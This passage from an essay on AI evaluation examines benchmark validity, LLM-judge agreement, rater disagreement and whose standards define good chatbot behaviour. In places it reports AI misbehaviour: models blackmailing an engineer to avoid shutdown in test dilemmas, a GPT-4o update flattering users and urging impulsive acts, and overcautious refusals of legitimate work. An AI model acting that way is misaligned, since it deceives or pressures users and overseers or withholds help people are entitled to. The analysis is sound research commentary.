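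The HELM set has only 81 models for 398 items, whereas human tests often have thousands of test-takers. Many of the models are closely related, such as three sizes of GPT-5, and the newest date from late 2025. Stewart and colleagues hid individual results rather than whole models, so their predictions don't show that the same three abilities would describe a new developer's models.

Factors can also come from the way researchers score the answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models quite differently. In a subset of benchmarks covering refusal, reasoning and comprehension, two benchmarks were more likely to produce similar rankings if both used an LLM judge than if both were meant to measure the same thing.

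### Scores that add up separate goods

A score can be useful without reflecting a single attribute. Doctors give newborn babies an Apgar score, which adds up points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. The score summarises several signs that matter, although, as Desai and colleagues point out, these signs need not correlate with each other.

Psychologists call a measure *reflective* if the items are effects of the attribute, and *formative* if the items make up the thing being measured. In symbols, a reflective measure treats each item as

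x_j = λ_j·η + error

where η is the attribute and λ_j is how strongly it affects the item. A formative score is a weighted sum of the items:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

To tell reflective items from formative ones, Bollen and Diamantopoulos suggest imagining a change in one item and asking whether it would change the thing being measured, according to *Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk based on multiple risk indicators*. Cooling a thermometer doesn't cure a fever, so the temperature reading is reflective. If a baby starts to breathe better, its condition has improved, so breathing is formative.

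A HarmBench score could be reflective or formative, depending on what it is meant to measure. Teaching a model to refuse one particular request by rote wouldn't change its general tendency to refuse, so a score for that tendency is reflective and should pass the test for a single ability. But the model would now help with one fewer harmful request, so a score for how much harm it avoids is formative. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can be good enough for ranking overall safety, and their results don't count against a formative score.

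The weights of a formative score are hard to justify. Copyright makes up a quarter of the HarmBench average because 100 of the 398 items are about copyright. P would score 59% and Q 70% if the three kinds of item counted equally, but P would score 91% and Q 57% if copyright didn't count. We can't use log-loss to decide which weighting is right, because the answer depends on how bad it is to reproduce a song compared with helping someone make a weapon.

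A scale can be internally consistent and still measure the wrong property. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, and three explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench and the similar SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (the correlations ranged from −0.67 to −0.77). The average correlation among these three benchmarks was −0.18. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised it to 0.78, but the reversed scores reward models for refusing harmless requests.

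The reversed scale is a good measure of strictness, but a model would get the highest score by refusing everything. Developers want models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so they need the unreversed version, in which the parts conflict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting such abilities separately and justifying the weights used in any total score. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* warns against the related mistake of dropping a component because it doesn't correlate with the rest, even though it is part of what researchers set out to measure.

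Calling a score formative doesn't settle whether it should be tested as a reflective measure if people use it as one. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* (2026) fits reflective models to an index based on word counts because researchers who use the index treat it as one comparable quantity. The paper doesn't claim that the index is reflective. Stewart and colleagues' audit is best understood in the same way. HELM's developers never proposed "harmful refusal" as an attribute, so the audit is evidence against a common way of reading the score, but not against the benchmark's other uses.

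### Which kind are attunement and coherence?

The chatbot team's attunement score seems formative when it describes a single reply, because correcting the reply's reading of the user's emotion makes it more attuned. But a weighted sum is the wrong formula, since it lets warmth make up for a misreading. The team could instead give points for warmth only when the reply identifies the right emotion.

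Customers will probably take the advertisement, "Attunement: 4.4 out of 7", to mean that the chatbot is good at understanding people. That is a reflective claim, which implies that chatbots that are better at recognising grief also tend to be better at recognising embarrassment and at working out what each user needs. The parts of AttuneBench diverge, which is a reason to doubt the claim, although some of the divergence may come from flaws in its tests. The team could compare many chatbots on its 200 scenarios and check whether one ability predicts the results. If it doesn't, the team could still publish an average, but it would have to defend the mix of scenarios and stop describing the average as a single skill.

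VanderWeele (2020) argues in *Constructed measures and causal inference* that both kinds of model usually misdescribe psychological and social constructs, because several parts of such a construct generally have effects. This matters for criterion evidence. If users of chatbots with higher attunement scores feel better a month later, the benefit might come entirely from accurate recognition of their emotions. In that case, a company that raised its score by making the chatbot warmer would not make users feel better.

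Coherence can also be treated as formative, but Ajayi and colleagues value it because they want behaviour in tests to predict behaviour elsewhere, which requires a more general tendency. The share of ladders on which a model's choices never go backwards is a formative summary of those choices. If a model that prefers a horse to a kayak stops preferring the kayak to a better horse, its preferences fit together better by definition, and nobody needs to suppose that a hidden attribute caused the change.

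We can test for that tendency by checking whether the models that are most coherent about one topic are also the most coherent about others. We can't infer this from the low average pass rate for personal freedom, because freedom may be a harder topic for every model. Ajayi and colleagues tested too few models to distinguish a harder topic from one that requires a second ability.

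## What can anchor a measure when the raters disagree?

Developers usually justify an LLM judge by showing that its scores agree with people's. This works when people agree with each other. If ten readers find a reply cruel and the judge scores it as kind, the judge is probably wrong. But if five find it cruel and five find it kind, either score will match half of them, and we can't tell which score is right until we know why the readers disagree.

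### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Using expert raters doesn't guarantee agreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 language-model replies to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated every reply on eight five-point scales, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. Depending on the scale, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect. The three disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where a bad reply could do great harm.

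If this disagreement is noise, averaging reduces it. One psychiatrist may be tired and another may miss a sentence, and such errors tend to cancel out. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With all the scales pooled, r was 0.27. The average of three psychiatrists therefore has a reliability of about 0.53, and the average of 25 would reach 0.90.

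But much of the disagreement was systematic. One scale covered whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4 on this scale, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of those a 2. In an interview, C explained that a reply earned a high grade only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. Their average for those 163 replies is 3, which neither of them thinks is right. Averaging the ratings of 25 psychiatrists would give a steadier score, but that score would depend on how many of them shared C's standard.

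Jafari and colleagues seem too pessimistic about this scale when they conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements. They could have replaced it with two questions, whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. A and C would probably give the same answers to both, and would then disagree only about whether the reminder is necessary. Chi and colleagues did something similar when they split emotional support into nine behaviours. Their raters first marked whether each behaviour was present and then how strong it was, and two LLM judges agreed substantially with clinically trained raters.

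Raters sometimes disagree systematically for reasons that have nothing to do with values. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges score how far a chatbot contradicted itself. Claude gave 222 conversations a score of 8 or more, and GPT-5.4 gave 218 of those a score below 3, most likely because the instructions didn't make clear whether 10 meant a lot of contradiction or none. Averaging these scores would be pointless, and the remedy is to rewrite the instructions. Jafari and colleagues' study may have had a similar problem, since they describe 5 as the best score on every scale but also treat higher harm scores as meaning more harm.

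A judge can match the consensus of a panel whose members disagree. In Keough (2026), *The Granularity Gap*, a judge's verdicts on sycophancy agreed well with the human consensus (a kappa of 0.78), although the human raters agreed much less with each other. This could be because averaging removed the raters' random errors, or because the judge sided with a majority that shared its standards. The panel of Keough and four people from his immediate circle was also a poor sample of users.

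### When two statistics disagree

LLM judges disagree with each other too. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 3,000 messages in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Each of the three then scored all 3,000 messages from 0 to 5 on several qualities. The rubric treats empathy as attunement and allows no more than 3 points for validation that is only for show. The researchers measured agreement in two ways:

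| Quality | Krippendorff's alpha | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tone consistency | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Crisis handling | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Boundary safety | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Affective complexity | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Empathy | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The three judges agreed least about empathy as measured by alpha, but their intraclass correlation was slightly lower for tone and affective complexity. Keeman and Keeman emphasise the alpha result, and suggest that training to please users has left all three judges unable to tell empathy from flattery.

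Krippendorff's alpha compares the judges' actual disagreement with chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is how much the judges disagree about the same message on average, and D_e is how much they would disagree if we shuffled the scores among the messages. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which Jafari and colleagues also used, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the messages:

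ICC = V_messages / (V_messages + V_judges + V_error)

V_judges is the variation due to some judges being more generous than others, and V_error is the remaining variation. Both statistics equal 1 when the judges agree perfectly on messages that differ.

Bunched scores usually lower alpha, although Keeman and Keeman say that alpha was high for tone because the judges gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5. When almost all scores are the same, shuffled scores agree too, so D_e (the disagreement expected by chance) is tiny and a few mismatches bring alpha down to zero. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* reports an alpha of 0.02 for ratings of language and clarity, although agreement was 0.88 on another statistic that is less sensitive to bunching.

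The gap may instead come from the version of alpha they used, which treats scores as ranks. It measures the distance between two scores by counting the ratings that lie between them, plus half the ratings at each of the two scores. The ICC uses the numerical difference between the scores. Here are two invented sets of ten messages, each scored by two judges.

| Scores from the two judges | Identical scores | Ordinal alpha | ICC |
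|---|---|---|---|
| Eight messages 5 and 5, one 5 and 4, one 4 and 5 | 80% | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Five messages 5 and 5, four 4 and 4, one 0 and 4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.38 |

In the first set, bunching brings both alpha and the ICC down to about zero. In the second, the judges disagree about only one message, but by four points. Few ratings lie between 0 and 4, so this version of alpha treats 0 and 4 as closer together than 4 and 5, while the disagreement lowers the ICC sharply. Keeman and Keeman could check whether something similar happened with tone by looking for messages that the judges scored very differently. For a safety measure, one message that one judge scores 0 and another scores 4 may matter more than the other nine messages.

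Neither statistic can show which judge is right, so Keeman and Keeman compared the judges with a psychologist who had scored 173 of the messages. The average of the three judges agreed fairly well with the psychologist on boundary safety (an ICC of 0.69) but hardly agreed on empathy (0.18). The judges often gave 4 or 5 to warm but hollow replies that the psychologist gave 1 or 2. However, he had helped design the rubric, and the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had a reliability of only 0.20 on empathy. A second psychologist might therefore have agreed with the judges.

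Averaging the judges' scores can also hide a serious failure. Claude marked 31% of replies to users in crisis as failures, GPT 27% and Gemini 10%. If Gemini is missing failures, its higher scores will raise the average on the most dangerous replies. Gemini also scored its own messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, which Keeman and Keeman treat as favouritism. But it scored the other models' messages higher too, by about 0.56 points based on the published averages, so less than half of the 0.99-point gap looks like favouritism.

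Keeman and Keeman address this by weighting the judges differently for each quality and training a smaller model on the weighted scores. For empathy, they chose weights that bring the scores closer to the psychologist's. For medical advice, they followed the stricter judges, because the psychologist had said his medical background made him lenient. This may be sensible, but the target then rests on their own view of a good reply as well as on his ratings. The trained model's agreement with that target can't show that their view is right.

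### Three certificates instead of people

Huang and colleagues want to do without a human standard altogether. They argue that people's ratings of supportive conversations agree too poorly (a correlation of about 0.45) to anchor anything. In their study, 49 models held short conversations with another model that played a user in distress. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the conversations on nine qualities, and four other judges scored a subset. The researchers propose that a measure can earn trust through three "certificates":

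1. Judges from different model families agree on how the models rank.
2. The findings hold up with judges other than the main one.
3. The measure recovers a known order of capability across a gap of 17 months between releases.

Their main finding concerns advice restraint, which means holding back solutions when someone wants to be heard. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for restraint fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average of all nine qualities fell by 0.32. Each quality counts for one ninth of the average, so the fall in restraint lowered it by only 0.27 points. None of the other 25 changes from one generation to the next was a fall of more than 0.5 points. A later model, GPT-5.4, regained 1.71 points.

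The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. The main judge gave GPT-5's ordinary replies an average of 5.91 for restraint, but two judges from other developers gave them between 8.1 and 8.5. When the researchers told GPT-5 to reflect feelings and give advice only if asked, the main judge's score rose by 3.46 points and the other two judges' by 1.67 and 1.50. Those two would probably also have found a smaller fall from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

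A count of phrases typical of unsolicited advice, such as "have you tried", supports the direction of the change. These phrases appeared in about 35% of GPT-5's turns and 18% of GPT-4.1's. Counting them requires no judgement about empathy, but it can't show whether the user would have welcomed the advice. Anna would probably call the change a loss, while Ben would want to know how many users needed help.

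The certificates are weaker than three separate checks would be. The first two rely on the same five judges, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so a bias that all five share would pass both. Such biases seem to be common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons with known answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. The formula for repeated conversations with the same person, used earlier for AttuneBench, also applies to judges who share errors:

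n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

The three judges therefore provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. It reports that all nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since good judges would all disagree with a wrong answer.

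Adding different judges helps only up to a point. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. More independent errors are little help if there are too many of them. Both studies could count errors because they had an answer key. Without a key for empathy, researchers can't tell how much of the judges' agreement comes from shared mistakes.

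A measure of fluency would also earn the third certificate, because more capable models tend to write more fluently, so it would recover the known order too. Huang and colleagues' main finding is that restraint can fall as capability rises, so a good measure of restraint should sometimes depart from that order.

People's ratings give the measure little support. On 64 real support conversations, the LLM judges' scores correlated at 0.40 with participants' ratings. Many of those ratings were tied near the top of the scale, and a statistic that handles ties properly gave only 0.15. Huang and colleagues point out that people agree with each other hardly any better. That makes the low correlation less damaging, but it isn't evidence that the judges are measuring the right thing. Huang and colleagues accept that the certificates can't replace a study in which people use the same rubric, and that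 their results hold only for the judges they used.

### Asking the models about themselves

Two measures that both rely on language models can agree with each other and still diverge from people's judgements. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. Each model rated itself on 300 statements 30 times and gave very consistent answers. But these self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of samples of the models' behaviour. The people's ratings agreed much better with those of LLM judges (0.51).

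Earlier studies had found similar gaps using human personality questionnaires, which may measure the wrong traits. This study used statements about chatbot behaviours, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and the gap remained. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as far more guarded. The closest match was for verbosity (0.40), but with only 25 models, even that could be due to chance.

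Models' self-reports of responsiveness, meaning how well they adapt to and engage with the user, correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. Anyone who checked the self-reports only against LLM judges would have thought them fairly accurate. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = .04) and was one of several comparisons, so the effect is not established. But it is still a reason not to validate an attunement score by asking a chatbot how attuned it is and having another model confirm the answer.

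### Changing what matters and changing what doesn't

A judge's reaction to an edit can be informative even if nobody knows what score the original text deserves. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues argue that a judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the surface of a text, and change it when an edit changes the quality that the judge is supposed to measure. They define two rates:

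S = share of surface edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

A judge needs both a high S and a high R. A judge that gives every reply a 4 has an S of 100% and an R of 0%, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0% and an R of 100%. Tests of bias usually measure only S. The padding test from the first section does this, so a judge that ignores its input would pass it.

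Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. In a claim such as "the method may improve performance in this basin", a meaningful edit might change "this basin" to "all basins" or delete "may", while a surface edit might reorder the clauses. Three people who didn't know which version was edited decided whether each edit changed how much the text claimed. The researchers kept an edit only if the majority's decision matched its intended effect.

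On average, seven AI judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the surface edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Even the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, kept its verdict after 44% of the meaningful edits. The judges changed their verdicts more often when an edit widened a claim (38%) than when it made a claim more confident (26%). Most of the judges were small, cheap models, so stronger ones may do better. Some judges may also have detected a change but rated it too small to alter the verdict.

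A judge this insensitive can still match many human labels, because quality and surface features often go together. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of replies, and the reply they find more attuned is also the longer one in 67 pairs. A program that always picks the longer reply will match 67 labels without measuring attunement. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs on surface features such as length and punctuation, and these programs matched 55% to 67% of the labels in four popular comparison datasets, where guessing would match 50%.

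RewardBench, one of these sets, was designed to keep judges from scoring well by choosing longer answers, and choosing the *shorter* answer is now right 59.7% of the time. The longer answer was favoured most often in MT-Bench, where it won 67% of human votes. People may have been voting for length, or the longer answers may have been better. We can't tell which from the labels alone, but we can test it by editing one reply while keeping its length the same.

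Swapping the replies to a devastated user and a relieved one, as suggested earlier, is a meaningful edit for attunement, and Anna and Ben should both expect it to lower the scores. If they disagree about which way the score should move after some other edit, that edit can't test the judge until they settle what attunement means. A judge could therefore pass every test based on clear cases while nobody knows how it should score the disputed ones.

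Surface edits need checking too. Chen and colleagues dropped padding from their planned edits because their annotators couldn't agree on whether it left the claims unchanged. Similarly, Ben might see an extra sentence of sympathy as padding, while Anna sees it as attunement. Before using the padding test, the team should ask people who haven't seen the judge's scores whether the padding changes anything that matters.

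### Known differences and users' outcomes

Researchers can also build a difference into the chatbots and check whether the measure detects it. Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-5 not to advise unless asked, and all three judges' scores for restraint rose. They present this as evidence that GPT-5 could still hold back, but it may also be the best evidence that they are measuring restraint. They also tested models designed to have particular traits, and 13 of 16 predictions about the scores came true. Keough's judge passed a similar test, in which models' average sycophancy score fell from 2.21 to 1.16 on a scale from 1 to 5 when they were directly instructed not to agree with false premises.

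However, an instruction may change more than one thing. A chatbot that stops giving advice will probably write shorter replies, and a judge that scores short replies higher would seem to detect restraint. The team should check that scores for unrelated qualities stay the same, and compare replies of similar length. A measure that detects a large difference may still miss the smaller differences between competing products.

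Keeping the model the same prevents another kind of mistake. Huang and colleagues first concluded that reasoning made models less restrained, because reasoning models scored about two points lower than ordinary ones. They then tested 11 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, three became significantly more restrained and none became significantly less so. They withdrew the claim, since the original gap must have come from other differences between the models.

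The remaining anchor is outcomes for users, which can be measured even if raters disagree about every reply. Chi and colleagues cite a 2017 randomised trial of Woebot, a cognitive behavioural therapy chatbot, whose users reported fewer symptoms of depression after two weeks. The trial is evidence that Woebot helps, but it doesn't validate any particular way of scoring replies. The randomised trial of three chatbots suggested earlier could test a score by showing whether the chatbots that score higher also help people more. Comparing only two would give weak evidence, because the higher-scoring one might help more for reasons unrelated to its score.

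Anna and Ben would still have to choose which outcome to use, because the version that leaves the most users feeling understood may not be the one that solves the most problems.

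## Whose idea of good behaviour should a measure use?

Anna and Ben can't choose an outcome without a view of what is good for users, and they might wonder why the choice should be theirs. They could instead go by what users prefer, what clinicians advise or what the company has promised in writing. They could also ask the people most affected, or the public. Researchers and companies have built evaluations on several of these standards, and each standard tends to go wrong in its own way.

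### What users like

The best argument for using users' preferences is that people usually know their own lives better than a company does. If a grieving user wants comfort and no advice, it seems presumptuous of Ben to overrule her. Preferences are also easy to collect, because most chatbots already have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

An update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, shows how this can fail. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Several changes may have contributed, including a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward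 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

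The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably a fair measure of whether people liked a reply. The weak step was inferring that a reply people liked had also served them well. A trial also averages over all conversations, so an update can score higher by pleasing most users slightly, even if it badly misleads a few who are in distress.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) recommends asking volunteers how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation, and using their answers for training only after someone has validated them. These follow-ups would catch users' regrets but could miss harm to other people. If a chatbot talks a woman into breaking with her sister, she may be perfectly content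 a month later even if the break hurt her sister.

### What experts advise

Experts may recognise dangers that users miss, such as behaviour that tends to make people dependent. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned such advice into a benchmark. They held listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists, consulted safety staff at several AI companies, and worked with lawyers in cases where young users had died by suicide or become sexually involved with chatbots. The resulting code has three principles: a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect users' relationships with other people, and not prolong conversations for their own sake.

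The benchmark tests nine rules, such as not claiming to have feelings and not flattering the user. A third of its 969 opening messages are real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest are rewritten from real ones. Each message comes with a list of the rules it tends to make models break, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether a reply breaks them. Of the 26 models, Grok 4.7 did best, breaking the rules in 13.8% of the checks, compared with 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 3, released 19 months before Grok 4.7, did worst at 67.3%.

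Specific rules make it easier for raters to agree. Pairs of human annotators gave the same verdict on 86.7% of replies (a kappa of 0.73), whereas the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study hardly agreed about empathy. The ranking of the models also barely changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, but the measured rates of rule-breaking did change. Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 28.5% of checks when Claude was the judge, but in 41.2% of the same checks when GPT-5.4 was. Some rules still require raters to judge what is fitting. Annotators agreed on 90% of the flattery checks, but Claude agreed with them on only 70%, perhaps because it applied a different standard for how much praise a message deserved.

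Agreement that a reply breaks a rule doesn't show that the rule is good. Suppose a chatbot tells a bereaved user, "I'm heartbroken for you." This reply might score well on *HEART*, which gives credit for sounding like a thoughtful person, but it breaks the *EUDAIMONIA* rule against claiming feelings. Both scores could be accurate because the two measures use different standards of good behaviour.

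The case for the rules is plausible but indirect. Research on human relationships links flattery and self-disclosure to liking, and Huang, Zhu and colleagues infer that the same behaviour from a chatbot can make users attached to it. They didn't follow users to check this, and they present a violation as a sign of risk, not as proof of harm. The code may also have been shaped by their asking psychologists which patterns of conversation were most concerning, which was bound to produce a list of dangers. If they had asked what helps lonely people, the code might have allowed more warmth.

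Other projects consider a broader range of outcomes. MIT Media Lab brought together 80 experts from more than 40 institutions in October 2025, and they drew up 26 categories of risk and 24 of opportunity. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) combines experts' views with several theories of well-being, and acknowledges that nobody can make a definitive list of the outcomes that matter. A long list is less likely to omit something important, but a developer still has to decide what to do when a chatbot improves in one category and gets worse in another.

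### What the developer wrote down

A company can also publish a description of how its models should behave and score them against it. Anthropic calls its description of Claude's intended values and behaviour a constitution. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic describes a preliminary attempt to measure how closely the model follows this document:

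1. Researchers chose 40 areas in which the constitution asks for something different from what a generic well-behaved model would do.
2. Another model created scenarios that forced a choice between the two, which produced about 1,000 conversations.
3. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 graded every conversation on 15 dimensions from −3 (a clear violation) to +3, with relevant passages from the constitution in its instructions.

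The dimensions include honesty, "hard constraints" and "overall spirit". Mythos Preview beat three earlier Claude models on eight of them and was statistically tied with the best of the three on the other seven. In its worst conversations it was usually too cautious, such as when it refused to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product. It also sometimes gave in when a user kept pressing it about whether its values were really its own.

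Adherence to a document is easier to validate than goodness because people can apply a standard they reject. An atheist can tell whether a meal is kosher. Similarly, Anna and Ben could both dislike the constitution but agree that a reply violates it. If they disagree, they can at least point to the passage they read differently.

This helps more with some passages than with others. The hard constraints are clearly defined, so most readers should agree on whether a model crossed one. To assess helpfulness, however, readers must judge whether the model's behaviour comes from genuine care or from a drive to please, which is seldom clear from a transcript. When a document uses contested terms, the original dispute continues as a dispute about how to interpret them.

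The averages can also mislead, because a grade of 0 means either that the dimension didn't come up or the response was unremarkable. Suppose psychological security comes up in 100 of 1,000 conversations. A model that gets +2 in 80 of them and −3 in the other 20 averages 0.1, and so does a model that gets +1 in all 100. Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial and that the grader may favour models that reason as it does. The most useful check would be to compare these grades with those of human readers, but Anthropic doesn't report doing this.

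The main objection is that Anthropic would be setting the standard used to judge its own model. A perfect score would show that Anthropic had built the model it described, but another company might describe a different one. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026, intended to guide models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

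The two companies' standards overlap, since Anthropic also grades its models on whether they undermine human oversight. But Anthropic has another dimension for whether a model takes the downsides of caution into account. A model that abandons a job whenever a rule might apply could do well by Microsoft's ranking but badly on that dimension.

### Communities and the public

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) worry that a narrow group of people sets the standards. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks that found the popular ones came mostly from elite Western institutions, and that several contained too many questions about men and Western places. Those benchmarks test knowledge, and the makers' background probably matters more in a test of tact, because customs around grief, praise and disagreement vary.

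A community can respond by writing its own standard. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) judges models by one religion's idea of a good life. If a Christian user has just lost her father and wants to talk about heaven, this standard may be closer to her idea of a good reply than any standard a panel of psychologists would write.

This is difficult because someone has to speak for the community. The people who reviewed drafts of the paper included staff from the Christian university Biola and the Bible publisher Biblica. They may know the theology well, but Christians disagree about grief, and the user might belong to a church that none of the reviewers attends. A high score would also mean little to a Muslim or an atheist.

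Public deliberation would bring people with different views together to hear evidence and argue before they decide. The best argument for it is legitimacy, since the people who have to live with chatbots would get a say. They would also have to answer each other's reasons, unlike users who press a thumbs-up button. Companies have taken smaller steps. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft asked for feedback on its draft. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it was exploring how to use "broader, democratic feedback" in setting ChatGPT's default behaviour. But inviting comments is not deliberation, and the company still decides which ones to act on.

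Deliberation may also produce only a conclusion vague enough for everyone to accept. If 100 citizens spend a weekend on the question and conclude that a chatbot should be "supportive but honest", Anna and Ben will both think this supports their view, and whoever writes the rubric will still have to decide what counts as supportive and honest.

### Stating the choice

A benchmark's makers can state and defend whichever standard they use. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They argue that these benchmarks are normative, because measuring safety requires a view of what counts as harm. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for their scale. The other 22 relied on their makers' judgement or a language model's labels, or gave no reason.

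Their proposal for making scores more realistic shows why the justification matters. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which make up 0.05% of real queries, so it would answer such a request about once in every 90,000 queries. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which make up 5.93% of queries, so it would answer one of those about once in every 110. The paper prints a much lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula. Harmful answers about sex would be about 800 times as common as harmful answers about self-harm. Whether they are the bigger problem depends on how many of them together would be as bad as helping one person to hurt themselves, and a psychiatrist, a church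 and a publisher of erotic fiction would probably disagree about that number.

If every benchmark defines harm differently, scores could become impossible to compare, and a company could choose the definition that makes its model look safest. Leaving the definitions unstated hides these problems without solving them. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition or none, so many published scores were never comparable.

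Benchmark makers could make their results somewhat more comparable by publishing the models' replies, so that others can score them by their own standards. If one chatbot scores higher than another on both Anna's rubric and Ben's, the team can choose it without resolving their disagreement.

### Training towards the measure

Developers also use such standards to train models, and a measure that worked well as a test may stop working once it becomes a target, so Messick's question about what happens when people act on a score is especially important here. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so user ratings were informative about models that weren't trained on them. Once OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for getting a thumbs-up, the model could earn one just by agreeing with the user.

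In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in older Claude models. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three such tests. The researchers then trained versions of it on different material, with the amount measured in tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word).

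| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Good advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

On these tests, training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas worked as well as training on 3 million tokens of advice. But training on the dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall result in an audit. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

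Other indirect training also carried over. Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. In another experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents survived later training. Anthropic ran all the audits itself, so an outside audit would be stronger evidence that the models had improved in general.

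The equation used earlier for reflective measures helps to explain the difference between dilemmas and advice. Let η be a model's general tendency to behave well, and let s and t be whatever it has learned that helps only on the test or only in the audit:

test score = λ₁η + s + error

audit score = λ₂η + t + error

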